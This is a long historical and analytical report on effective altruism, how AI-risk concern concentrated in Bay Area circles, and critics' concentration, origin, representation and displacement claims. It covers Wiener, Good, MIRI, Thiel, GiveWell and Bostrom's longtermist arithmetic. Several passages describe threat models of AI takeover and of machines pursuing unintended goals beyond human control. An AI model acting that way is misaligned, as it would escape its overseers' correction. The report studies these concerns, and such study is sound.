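# Effective altruism and the concentration of AI-risk concern in Bay Area technology circles

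## What effective altruism is and what its critics say about AI risk

Effective altruism is a movement, and a set of organisations, whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. It dates from about 2009 and first became known for charity to the world's poorest people. Since then, much of its money and many of its most committed members have shifted to the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone or take control of the future from humans. Much of this work happens in the San Francisco Bay Area, near the companies that build the technology. Critics say that a small technology elite there presents its own worry as one shared by the nation, or by humanity.

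*Effective Altruism* (Pummer and MacAskill 2019), an encyclopedia entry co-written by MacAskill, a founder of the movement, describes effective altruism as a project rather than a moral theory. Participants use evidence and reason to learn how to do the most good, then try to do it without breaking moral constraints such as those against lying and stealing. They need not be utilitarians, who judge every act by the well-being it produces, or believe that doing the most good is always a duty. "Good" tentatively means well-being, and everyone's well-being counts equally, whatever their race, gender or nationality. This implies what members call cause neutrality, the view that people should choose a problem based on how much good they can do, not on a personal connection such as a relative's death from a disease.

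In *What is effective altruism?*, the Centre for Effective Altruism leaves individuals to decide what significant personal action means for them, and describes a community committed to principles rather than to any particular cause. In practice, members mostly change where they give or what they do for a living. Over 11,000 people have pledged a tenth of their income to high-impact charities, according to *Find the best ways to help others*, the front page of the movement's main website.

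Effective altruists have worked mostly on the health of very poor people, the treatment of farm animals, and risks to the survival of humanity, chiefly pandemics and AI. They make much the same case for each, that the problem is large and most donors neglect it, so an extra dollar should do a lot of good. For example, *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's longer introduction, points to the nearly ten billion land animals that live and die in American factory farms every year. Advocacy to end factory farming gets about $97 million, compared with some $5 billion for pet shelters.

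### Comparing charities and comparing causes

Two of the charities in *Our Top Charities*, by GiveWell, a charity evaluator that developed alongside the movement, show how the reasoning works when the data are good. Helen Keller Intl supplies young children with vitamin A at about $2 per child per year, and the Against Malaria Foundation supplies mosquito nets at about $6 each. Most children who get a supplement or a net would have survived without it, so a donor needs to know the cost per death averted. GiveWell estimates this at $3,500 for the vitamin A programme and $5,500 for the nets, averaged over the funding it directed from 2022 to 2024. At those rates, a million dollars saves about 286 lives through vitamin A or about 182 through nets.

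Even here, GiveWell does not automatically favor the cheaper option. It rates the evidence for nets slightly higher because results for vitamin A vary more between studies. GiveWell (2017) warns that its estimates have many limitations and says it also gives weight to a charity's track record.

The gap between these two charities is much smaller than the gap between either of them and ordinary giving. Our World in Data's *Many of us can save a child's life* (2024) cites a study in which laypeople estimated that the best charity for the world's poor was about 1.5 times as effective as the average one, while 45 experts estimated that it was about 100 times as effective. Our World in Data has since received a grant from GiveWell, which it discloses. If the experts are even roughly right, choosing where to give matters far more than giving somewhat more, which is the movement's founding insight.

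Vitamin A and nets are easy to compare because both save children's lives. Cause prioritisation, the choice of which problem to work on in the first place, has no such common unit. The usual method comes from Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna mainly back and which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* sets it out. (80,000 Hours is the movement's careers adviser.) The method splits the good that an extra dollar does into factors that people can estimate one at a time:

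good done per extra dollar = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources per extra dollar)

Effective altruists compare problems by their scale, solvability and neglectedness. These factors are defined so that the intermediate quantities cancel when they are multiplied, leaving the good done per extra dollar, which is what a donor cares about. Neglectedness matters because an extra dollar is a larger percentage increase in spending on a problem that receives little money. The world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and under $100 million on factory farming, so factory farming is more than a thousand times as neglected.

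Scale is the weak point in ranking AI against malaria, because it requires a judgement about how many years of healthy life equal a given cut in the risk of extinction. 80,000 Hours' scoring table gives a 0.1% reduction in that risk the same score as saving 100 million years of healthy life every year, which it illustrates with a cure for cancer. No trial could confirm that equivalence, and 80,000 Hours itself calls such trade-offs extremely uncertain and heavily dependent on worldview and value judgements. A ranking that puts AI above malaria therefore deserves less confidence than GiveWell's estimate for malaria nets, even though both may come from the same movement.

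Neglectedness also raises a difficulty that bears directly on the critics' case. If a group cares about a problem much more than most people do, the method will tend to rank that problem highly because most people have left it alone. 80,000 Hours recognizes this and adds that neglect is a good sign only if others neglect the problem for bad reasons. A large part of the disagreement between the two sides is whether the rest of the world ignored AI catastrophe for bad reasons or had considered the idea and found it unconvincing.

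### Existential risk, longtermism and the rationalists

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects. A stable worldwide tyranny could count, even if nobody died. Pummer and MacAskill present the arithmetic that makes such risks seem so important as an objection to effective altruism. Earth alone could host about 10^16 people (ten million billion) over the next billion years. If each of those lives counts as much as a present one, cutting the risk of extinction by one part in a trillion is worth 10,000 lives in expectation, more than a programme certain to save 1,000 people today. They reply that effective altruism does not presuppose any view on how to weigh possible future people, or on whether to gamble on tiny probabilities.

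Longtermists hold that effects on the very long-term future are among the most important considerations in deciding what to do. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025), whose contributors include critics as well as supporters, takes "long-term" to mean thousands or even millions of years. In *'Longtermism'*, MacAskill (2019) distinguishes the view that influencing the long-term future for the better is *a* key moral priority of our time from the stronger view that it is *the* key priority.

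The rationalist community is a social circle rather than a doctrine. It grew around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, is centred in Berkeley, and was worried about AI before effective altruism existed. The EA Forum's *History of effective altruism* describes a large and continuing overlap between the two communities and a shared taste for careful, evidence-based reasoning.

Longtermists, rationalists and people who worry about existential risk are therefore often the same people, but they need not be. Someone who expects an AI disaster within twenty years can want to prevent it for the sake of people alive now, without having any view about the distant future. A longtermist may think that better political institutions matter more than any particular risk of extinction. Many rationalists have no special interest in charity. A donor who buys malaria nets on GiveWell's advice is fully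 an effective altruist, and may find AI risk far-fetched.

Two research fields also have confusingly similar names. In this report, AI safety means the research and policy field that grew from concern about catastrophic or uncontrolled advanced AI. AI ethics means the field concerned with bias, labour, surveillance, accountability and other harms of AI systems already in use. The fields overlap and share some people, but they have different founders and funders and a history of mutual irritation.

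The leading AI companies aim to build systems that match or exceed people at every task. Those who fear a catastrophe argue that such systems could speed up technological progress enormously, and that whoever controlled them might gain power that nobody could check. They also fear that nobody would control the systems. *Effective altruism in depth* compares humanity's position in that case to that of chimpanzees, whose future depends on a more capable species. On this view, safety depends on solving the "alignment problem", which is how to make AI systems continue to further human values as they become more capable than the people who built them. Only a few thousand researchers work on this problem, while hundreds of thousands or more work on making the systems more powerful.

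### Four claims inside one criticism

MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) brings together most of the critics' charges. These differ in kind, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

The *concentration claim* is that concern about AI catastrophe belongs to a socially and geographically narrow group. MIT Technology Review describes the movement's early leaders as people of one social and professional class with a technocratic outlook, and its members as mostly white and male. Other evidence comes from membership surveys, the addresses of funders and employers, and co-authorship studies. Co-authorship studies can measure homophily, the tendency to work with people like oneself, as the share of ties that stay within a group. High homophily would suggest that AI safety is a closed epistemic community, meaning a network of people who share beliefs about a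 problem, standards of evidence and a policy aim. But all of this evidence describes the people who work on the problem, and the worry itself could still be common. Finding out requires asking the general public, AI researchers with no link to the movement, and people in other countries.

A harsher charge, the *origin claim*, is that members hold this concern more because of social ties and money than because of evidence. Luke Kemp, a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, told MIT Technology Review that a few large funders share an ideology and select, knowingly or not, the ideas they like, so people must speak the funders' language to advance. This could happen even if every believer were sincere, since funders need only hire people who already agree. Evidence that beliefs shift after people join the movement or take its grants would support the claim,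 as would evidence that doubters lose their jobs. Evidence that people held the concern before there was money in it, reached it without ties to the movement, or kept it despite serious harm to their own interests would count against the claim. Clear evidence either way is unlikely, because when someone hears an argument from a friend and finds it convincing, both the friend and the argument contribute to the belief, and a survey can't measure how much each contributed.

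The *representation claim* is that the group presents its own concern as that of a nation or of humanity when it is not. For this to be true, members must speak for others, and those others must disagree or not care much. Open letters, testimony and lobbying can show that members speak for others, and opinion polls can show what those others think, though a poll that asks whether AI might destroy humanity measures something different from one that asks people to name what worries them most. Readers can also easily mistake a claim about who would suffer for a claim about who is worried. Someone who says "This could kill everyone" is making a claim about who would suffer, and can still admit that hardly anyone agrees.

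An MIT Technology Review article opens with Carrick Flynn's 2022 run for Congress in Oregon, which had $11 million in support from a political action committee that the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried had set up. Flynn campaigned on economic growth and preparedness for pandemics and other disasters, struck many Oregonians as far-fetched, and lost the Democratic primary. The result is some evidence of how local voters respond to an outside donor's priorities. It is little evidence of their views on AI, and voters who distrusted the money may not have objected to the cause.

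Timnit Gebru, a leading researcher in AI ethics, makes the *displacement claim*, that attention to AI catastrophe takes money and attention from harms that other people already suffer. She told MIT Technology Review that effective altruists want to pull billions of dollars into science-fiction scenarios "while people are starving". Members can hardly reject the idea in principle, since *Effective altruism in depth* lists the recognition of trade-offs among the movement's defining principles. But the claim is hard to test because it depends on where the money would otherwise go. A fall in the share of the movement's money spent on malaria nets doesn't show displacement if the total is rising, and money that leaves AI safety might go to pandemic research or stay with the donor rather than reach people who study biased algorithms. Attention may be scarcer than money, because a legislature can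 pass only so many bills. The claim would be supported by a case where funding, press coverage or legislation for present harms fell as attention to catastrophe rose, and nothing else explained the fall better. If both rose together, that would count against the claim.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. If the concern were confined to a few thousand people who say openly that they are unusual, the concentration claim would be true and the representation claim false. Concentration also does not establish the origin claim, since concern about earthquakes in a particular fault zone may be concentrated among seismologists simply because they have studied it. Money and publicity could also spread a poorly supported fear to most of a population, and the origin claim would then be true of a concern that was no longer concentrated. The displacement claim does not depend on concentration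 either, because a worry that everyone shares can crowd out other problems at least as much as a worry that few people share.

### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

Even if the origin claim were correct in every detail, it would not follow that AI is safe. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to judge a belief false because of how people came to hold it. A man may believe a bridge is unsafe only because his brother-in-law sells bridge inspections, but the bridge may still have a crack in it, and someone has to inspect it to find out.

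Most people cannot inspect the argument about AI for themselves, though, and have to decide whom to trust, so how members came to their belief does matter. If they would have come to believe in the danger whether or not it was real, their belief is no evidence of it. Agreement among believers is also weaker evidence when they learned from one another. A thousand people who took an idea from the same few blogs are closer to one independent opinion than to a thousand. A salary that depends on the belief is another reason to give it less weight. All this takes away a reason to believe in the danger, but it gives no reason to think the danger is not real and does not affect any evidence that outsiders can check.

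The movement's favourite precedent is the COVID-19 pandemic. *Effective altruism in depth* says that researchers in the movement argued as early as 2014 that a large pandemic was likely within our lifetimes, and it puts the death toll of COVID-19 at over 21 million. The example shows that a small circle's unfashionable worry can be right, but not that the circle is reliable, because the movement chose the example itself and a fair test would also count the misses.

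The distinction now has political consequences. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that opponents of regulation attack effective altruism to discredit the wider anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. Whether that anxiety is well founded does not depend on who voiced it first. The administration also has interests, including a stock market that has depended heavily on AI companies, but by the same reasoning those interests are not evidence that the danger is real.

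## Two separate beginnings, 2000 to 2011

People feared that machines might escape human control long before effective altruism or the rationalist community existed. Two mathematicians set out most of the reasoning in the 1960s, and neither worked in California. Around 2000, a group that had met on internet mailing lists started trying to build a superhuman AI, but soon became frightened of the idea. A few years later, some philosophers in Oxford and financiers in New York separately began asking which charities did the most good. A handful of people in Oxford belonged to both circles, and by 2011 the two circles were dealing with each other directly.

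### Wiener and Good in the 1960s

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Some draughts programs of the time learned from past games and could beat the people who had written them after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener thought that a machine could be dangerous without being cleverer than its owner, because it might finish acting before people understood what it was doing.

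Wiener also worried that a machine's goals might not match what people wanted. A bottle factory owner who set his factory to maximise output might go bankrupt with unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that learned war from war games could win on points while losing the country, if the game's rules didn't reflect what the country wanted. He concluded that people who cannot interrupt a machine should make sure its purpose is the one they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". AI safety researchers still describe the alignment problem in much the same way. But Wiener expected the brain to remain better than the machine at some level of thought for a long time.

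I. J. Good was a British statistician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he argued that anyone who could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard could probably build one with a baby's at many times the cost, and one with a baby Newton's for slightly more. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a better one. Good was cheerful about this prospect. He wanted the United Nations to control a single machine, and guessed that this would happen in 1978.

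In a 1965 paper, Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is such an activity, so this machine could design better machines, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the paper usually drop Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". They also drop the opening sentence, in which Good wrote that human survival depended on building the machine soon. In 1998, aged 82, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would stop anyone from preventing a takeover.

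The worry therefore began outside the Bay Area. Wiener lived in Massachusetts, and Good lived in England until 1967 and in Virginia after that. Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) traces the idea of a rapid machine takeover to Turing in 1951, and Wiener credited the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler. They all wrote long before anyone could earn a living from the concern, which counts against the simplest form of the origin claim. Their writings are weaker evidence that the danger is real, and Good's predicted date was badly wrong.

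### The mailing lists and the Singularity Institute

In the 1990s, the idea was taken up by transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Many of them talked on an email list called Extropians. They called the moment when machines overtake people "the Singularity", a term they took from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to criticise Vinge's concept before an open discussion on the list in September 1998, and 13 did. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) records that the invitations went to Good, to a young philosopher named Nick Bostrom, and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who turned 19 during the discussion. They also went to eminent outsiders such as the physicist Freeman Dyson.

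In March 1999, Yudkowsky launched a mailing list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible", in the words of the announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999). He sketched the future he wanted in *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) and wrote, "I intend to spend my life making it real." In July 2000, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Atlanta with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. When a fellow transhumanist asked whether the institute meant to do research on the Singularity or to exercise a belief system, Yudkowsky answered, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence." Atkins (2000) quoted this answer to the Extropians in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal*.

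Yudkowsky's plans for AI included safety early on. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described how to design an AI with benevolent goals, but he did not yet believe that the project could end in disaster. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled looking back in late 2002 at his 1997 proposals and realising that, so far as they were coherent, they would have killed everyone. He had previously argued that developers who paused for safety would lose to those who didn't care about it. Now he thought he should stop until he knew it was safe to continue, even though saying "I'm not ready to write code" lowered his status among people who wanted to build AI.

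He wrote this account six years after the event, and people tend to embellish stories about changing their minds as time passes. Still, an argument from 2006 suggests that the institute's view had changed. In the comments on Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a reader quoted the institute's website, which still promised to "accelerate the arrival of the Singularity", and asked why people who dreaded the Singularity would hasten it. Tyler Emerson, the executive director, replied that parts of the site were four or five years out of date and that he was not confident of a good outcome. The reader's question was still fair, because the institute hoped to build a friendly AI itself if research showed that this was possible.

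Yudkowsky changed his mind more than two years before the institute moved to the Bay Area in February 2005, and before it had any rich patron, so money is a poor explanation for the change. Social ties explain more, because he had spent years among people who took superintelligence for granted. He changed his view of whether superintelligence would go well, but he never seems to have doubted that it was coming.

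### Thiel's money, the Summits and LessWrong

The institute had little money when it moved. In 2004, a three-month fundraising drive brought in $35,000, according to the encyclopedia article *Singularity Institute* (2011). Then Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal who ran a San Francisco hedge fund, offered to match up to $100,000 in donations, and the drive that ended in February 2006 raised $200,000. Thiel joined the institute's advisory board that month, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) announced another matching challenge backed by Thiel, for $400,000. Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, a secondary source, puts the foundation's total gifts to MIRI at over $1.6 million.

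In early 2011, the institute's staff said that they had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel, or between a third and a half of the total. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 a year, a colleague earned $36,000, and some research fellows got little more than room and board. At these levels of pay, it is unlikely that the staff believed in the danger for the sake of a salary. But without Thiel, far fewer people could have worked on it full-time, and a patron's preferences can determine which beliefs get institutional support.

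Emerson said that Thiel became involved partly because Yudkowsky's work impressed him. Thiel's other giving suggests that he liked radical projects in general. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley's Wealthy to Back "Breakthrough" Philanthropic Causes* describes an event where he offered to match donations to eight groups, including the Singularity Institute, the Seasteading Institute, which wants to found communities at sea, and the SENS Foundation, which works on reversing ageing.

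The Singularity Summits show the same mixture of hope and fear. The first was a free one-day event at Stanford on May 13, 2006, with Thiel and Emerson as moderators and Thiel's hedge fund among the sponsors. Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded the press release to the Extropians in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*. In it, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that by the 2040s civilisation would be billions of times more intelligent. Bostrom's topic was whether superintelligence would help to reduce existential risks, and Yudkowsky's was how to shape the intelligence explosion for humanity's benefit. According to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, the event became annual, alternated between New York and the Bay Area from 2009, and regularly drew over 800 people. The optimists later got their own base in the Bay Area, Singularity University, and Kurzweil was its driving force. He had also served on the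 Singularity Institute's board, but *The Singularity Wars*, an insider's history, describes the two organisations as heading in very different directions.

Yudkowsky had wanted recruits since at least 2003, when he told another mailing list, SL4, that the institute (SIAI) needed "extremely bright programmers". He planned to attract them with a book on rationality, but instead wrote several years of essays, many of them on Overcoming Bias, a blog that Hanson started in November 2006. He used those posts to launch LessWrong in February 2009. That year, the institute called LessWrong "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" and said that many of its visiting fellows had first heard of the institute there. Timelines adds that several of the institute's larger donors first came across it through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction.

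This is better evidence for the origin claim than anything about salaries. People came to LessWrong for advice on thinking clearly, and there they read the argument about AI from Yudkowsky, who had taught them how to judge arguments. They also heard objections, including from Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in late 2008 over whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. Hanson thought this unlikely.

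According to the institute, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for anyone with a good rebuttal to the argument, found nobody, and became a donor. He and another supporter then offered to match donations of up to $125,000 in the winter of 2010–11. Few donors check a charity's central premise so carefully, but several days of searching in one region would reach few of the world's sceptics, and an expert who thought the idea silly might never have prepared a rebuttal.

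### The charity circle

The other history begins with "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", which the philosopher Peter Singer wrote in 1972, partly in response to hunger in Bangladesh. Most people think that someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond must wade in, even if it ruins a good suit. Singer explained this by a general principle, that people ought to prevent serious suffering when they can do so at small cost to themselves. Money can prevent suffering far away, and Singer saw no reason for distance to weaken the duty. By this argument, people who spend on luxuries are in much the same position as someone who walks past the pond.

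Many philosophers find this too demanding, since there is always another child to save. The argument also has a practical gap, because the passer-by can see that wading in will save the child, but a donor usually has no idea what a cheque will do.

A group of colleagues in finance wanted to choose charities well but found that good data on them often did not exist. In 2007, two of them, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, started GiveWell in New York to do the research full-time, with money from the others. They could draw on a growing body of randomised trials, in which development economists such as Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee had tested remedies for poverty roughly as doctors test drugs.

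In Oxford, the philosopher Toby Ord was applying Singer's argument to his own life. When he was a student, people had often retorted that if he believed such things, he should give all his money to starving people in Africa, and in time he began to wonder why not. According to the EA Forum's history, he calculated that one charity could cure a person of blindness for about £24, and that if he lived on a student's budget throughout an academic career, his donations could cure about 42,000 people. That implies donations of about £1 million. In November 2009, he launched Giving What We Can with William MacAskill and Bernadette Young, for people who would pledge a substantial part of their income. In its first year, 64 people joined and pledged a total of $21 million, an average of about $330,000 each.

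MacAskill and Ben Todd then founded 80,000 Hours, at first called High Impact Careers, in February 2011. None of these organisations needed a view about AI. Their founders worked in finance and academic philosophy, which were also narrow circles, but different from that of Thiel's guests.

### Oxford and "Astronomical Waste"

Bostrom had ties to both groups. Like Thiel, he advised the Singularity Institute, and he co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), for which Yudkowsky wrote chapters. He was also a philosopher at Oxford, where in 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute to study, among other things, threats to human survival. He and Ord published a paper on status quo bias in 2006, three years before Giving What We Can began.

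His paper "Astronomical Waste" (2003) gave the two circles a common argument. It runs roughly as follows.

1. A technologically mature civilisation could settle other stars and use their energy to support people with lives worth living. Bostrom supposed ten billion people around an average star. With about ten trillion stars in our supercluster of galaxies, that makes 10^23 people alive at once.
2. Until settlement begins, all that energy goes to waste. If possible future lives count as much as present ones, even a short delay costs an enormous number of them.
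3. This seems to be a case for developing technology as fast as possible. But the stars will last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a sliver of the total, while extinction loses everything.
4. Anyone who wants to maximise total well-being should therefore care about safety far more than speed.

The third step is simple arithmetic. Suppose that the future would last *T* years and hold total value *V*, spread evenly over time. Cutting the risk of extinction by a probability *p* gains *pV*. A delay of *t* years loses (*t*/*T*)*V*. The two are equal when

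*t* = *p* × *T*

Bostrom argued that reducing risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. If the future lasts a billion years, one percent of it is ten million years.

Bostrom differed sharply from the Singularitarians of 1999, who shared his hopes for technology but wanted it at once. He also extended Singer's argument that distance in space does not weaken a duty to help, by treating distance in time the same way.

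The conclusion depends on counting people who will never exist as a loss. Bostrom granted that someone who cares only about people now alive has more reason to hurry, since many of them will die before the benefits arrive. The arithmetic also holds only if delay does not itself add to the risk and someone can find an action that reduces it. The argument is not specific to any one danger, so a reader could accept every step and work on preventing asteroid impacts. Moving from "Astronomical Waste" to concern about AI also requires Good's premise that machines will overtake people and Wiener's that they may pursue the wrong purpose.

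Some readers immediately saw what it meant for charity. In *Astronomical Waste*, a post on a stock-market speculator's blog, Peter (2007) concluded that under most reasonable ethical systems philanthropy should go mainly to preventing the extinction of intelligent life. He warned that some readers might overestimate the chance that other beings already occupy most of the universe, which would mean that human extinction wastes less of it. Effective altruists came to weigh such reasoning against malaria nets in the years after 2012.

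Several other people linked the circles. Ord and MacAskill had been active on Felificia, an online forum for utilitarians, as had Carl Shulman, who by 2011 was working at the Singularity Institute, trying to get its ideas into academic journals. Sam Bankman-Fried was another member. Around 2010, a charity-minded utilitarian could come to AI risk through a philosophy department or a web forum without going to California.

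### 2011: an interview and a name

In February 2011, Karnofsky interviewed the Singularity Institute's staff, roughly as he might have interviewed any other charity. He wanted to know whether to tell the institute's existing donors that it was a "hold" or a "sell". According to Karnofsky's notes (2011), he already accepted much of the theory, including that an unfriendly AI was an existential risk and that a friendly one would be enormously beneficial. But he doubted that this team could do anything about it.

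His reason was that the people best placed to judge the institute's arguments mostly ignored or disagreed with them. The staff pointed to Thiel and Tallinn, who were impressive but not AI researchers. Karnofsky replied that a group with rare insight should be able to show results such as patents, strong publications or useful products, and he suggested trying speech recognition or translation. The staff feared that spreading knowledge of how to build general AI would increase the danger. Their answer was coherent, but it left outsiders with less evidence for judging the institute.

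Some people had told Karnofsky that even a minute chance of saving the world would justify a donation, whether or not he believed in the team. He rejected this as "Pascal's Mugging", the rationalists' name for an argument in which a large enough promised benefit outweighs any doubt about whether it is real. The staff said they rejected it too. They also did not need much more money at the time, although a project to build a friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year. Karnofsky then corresponded with Tallinn in May and June. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was on their first call.

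Meanwhile, the Oxford groups Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours wanted to form a single charity so that they could hire staff, and the charity needed a name. They also had no good word for the people they were trying to recruit. The usual term was "do-gooder", but MacAskill wrote in an October 2011 email that "it sucks". He reproduced the email in *The history of the term 'effective altruism'*. The shortlists included "hardcore", "utilitarian" and "benetarian". In December the voters, among them Ord and the philosopher Nick Beckstead, chose "Centre for Effective Altruism". MacAskill had meant it only as the name of a legal entity and thought "effective altruism" was too abstract to catch on.

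The AI circle used the phrase "effective altruism" first. In January 2003, a contributor named Anand wrote a page titled "EffectiveAltruism" for the wiki of the SL4 mailing list. He compared donating to an AIDS charity with less emotionally satisfying ways of doing more good, and cited work on the Singularity as the best example he knew. Yudkowsky used "effective altruist" in 2007, but later said that calling him its inventor might give him too much credit. The phrase is so plain that the Oxford group quite possibly came up with it independently.

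The movement took a while to settle on a name. In March 2012, Jeff Kaufman, an early member, was still leaning towards "Smart Giving" or "Effective Giving" in *A Name for a Movement?*. He listed six projects he thought belonged to the movement, including GiveWell, Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, but not the Singularity Institute.

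## How AI risk became a leading priority, 2012 to 2016

Four years after Kaufman left the Singularity Institute off his list, the movement's largest funder made AI risk a major priority. Leading figures had accepted the argument one at a time, roughly in order of how close they already were to Bostrom. *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (Gleiberman, 2023), a critical study of the movement's own writings, reports that Ord was a researcher at Bostrom's institute in 2007, when he had the idea for Giving What We Can. Beckstead was engaging with existential risk by 2010, and MacAskill was writing about it approvingly by 2012. Karnofsky did not accept the argument until 2015, but his change of mind mattered most because he helped decide where Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune went.

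### Karnofsky's objections in 2012

Karnofsky had never dismissed AI risk. In a post for GiveWell (2010), he wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. But he didn't think the Singularity Institute was a strong opportunity for donors. People kept asking GiveWell about the institute, so in May 2012 he gave his reasons on LessWrong, where its supporters would see them.

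In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky criticised both the plan and the organisation. The institute wanted to work out how to give a superhuman AI goals compatible with what people want, because nobody would be able to stop such a machine once it was running. Even if the institute succeeded and 100 brilliant and experienced people checked its argument that the goals were safe, Karnofsky put the chance of disaster at over 90% if anyone then switched the machine on. He argued that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them first, and that this one would allow no second attempt.

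Karnofsky thought there was a safer way to build AI, and his example was Google Maps, which works out the best-scoring route and displays it, leaving the user to decide whether to drive it. He called such a program a tool. An "agent" does the same calculation and then carries out the best action itself. He argued that if programmers can separate the calculating from the acting, they can leave the acting out, and that a very powerful tool might help people design a safe agent later. Supporters of the institute answered that somebody would build agents anyway in a race for power. Karnofsky replied that anyone so reckless was unlikely to slow down and use the institute's safety theory. He concluded that the institute's work, if it affected the danger at all, would probably increase it.

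His complaints about the organisation were blunter. In 2009, the institute had lost $118,803 to theft, over a fifth of that year's budget. He saw little evidence for its claims of special insight. Famous backers such as Thiel and Kurzweil did not reassure him either, because their talks at the Summits made him suspect that they disagreed with its views. He advised donors who cared about existential risk to set money aside until a better organisation came along.

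The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft and agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had never clearly answered. Karnofsky still called the reduction of existential risk a fairly promising area for philanthropy and planned to investigate it.

The philosophers resisted the argument less. In November 2012, MacAskill posted *Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours, and Meta-Charity* on LessWrong to raise money for the two organisations. The post includes a survey of 26 members of 80,000 Hours, in which 34% (about nine people) planned to give to existential risk and 61% (about sixteen) to global poverty. The sample is small, but it shows that existential risk already had a following inside an organisation known for advising people to earn money and give it away.

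Beckstead had helped start the first American chapter of Giving What We Can, at Rutgers University in 2010. His doctoral dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), gave longtermists the lengthy philosophical defence they had lacked. Until then, the usual source for the case for prioritising the distant future was "Astronomical Waste", an essay of about five pages. When Karnofsky tried such arguments on his friends, they generally found the arguments crazy but hard to refute.

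### How much depends on future people

The philosopher Brian Berkey told the student magazine 34th Street (2026) that, from a longtermist perspective, global poverty becomes "a rounding error" compared with the threat of extinction.

Suppose that malaria prevention saves a life for $5,000, which is close to GiveWell's estimates. A million dollars then saves 200 lives. If extinction would cost *N* lives, and a million dollars spent on AI safety cuts its probability by *p*, the expected number of lives saved is *pN*. The two gifts do equal good when

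*p* = 200 / *N*

The threshold *p* is 2.5 in 100 million if only the 8 billion people now alive are counted, and 2 in 100 trillion if 10^16 future people are counted. Including future people therefore lowers the threshold by a factor of 1.25 million.

Few people have an intuition for such numbers, so it helps to scale the gift up to a billion dollars and ask what share of the total risk it would have to remove.

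| Chance that AI causes extinction | Share to remove, counting people alive now | Share to remove, counting 10^16 future people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 5 billion |
| 1% | 1 in 400 | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 5 million |
| 1 in a million | Impossible | 1 in 50,000 |

A donor who counts only people alive today needs to know how large the risk from AI is. If it is 10%, a billion dollars that removed 1/4,000 of it would do as much good as the same sum spent on malaria nets, and a reduction of that size seems achievable. If it is one in a million, even eliminating it would save fewer lives than the nets. A donor who counts 10^16 future people hardly needs to know this, because almost any reduction in almost any risk would do more good than the nets.

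The longtermist version therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption about future people. Discounting them doesn't change this much. If each future life counts for only 1% of a present one, the target is still 12,500 times easier to meet than if future people count for nothing. This is also a reason to be suspicious of the argument, since it supports the same gift whether the danger is one in ten or one in a million, and so hardly depends on facts about AI.

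### Objections to the calculation

Karnofsky had already rejected appeals to a tiny chance of success as Pascal's Mugging. He later found that the Singularity Institute's staff and Bostrom's colleagues seldom argued that way, and that they generally expected to show that their key scenarios had a probability of at least 1% or 10%.

A donation can be worthwhile even if it has only a small chance of making a difference. At $5,000 per life saved, a $6 malaria net has roughly one chance in 800 of saving a life, yet critics don't call buying one a case of Pascal's mugging. The estimate for nets is based on trials, but no trial can measure how much a research grant changes the probability of extinction. From the figures alone, a donor can't distinguish a good guess from one that is wrong by a factor of a million.

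Kaufman developed this point in a talk at the movement's 2015 conference, where he argued for working on global poverty. He said researchers might decide that a safe AI needed certain theorems, prove them and win the respect of other mathematicians. If they had chosen the wrong theorems, they would never find out.

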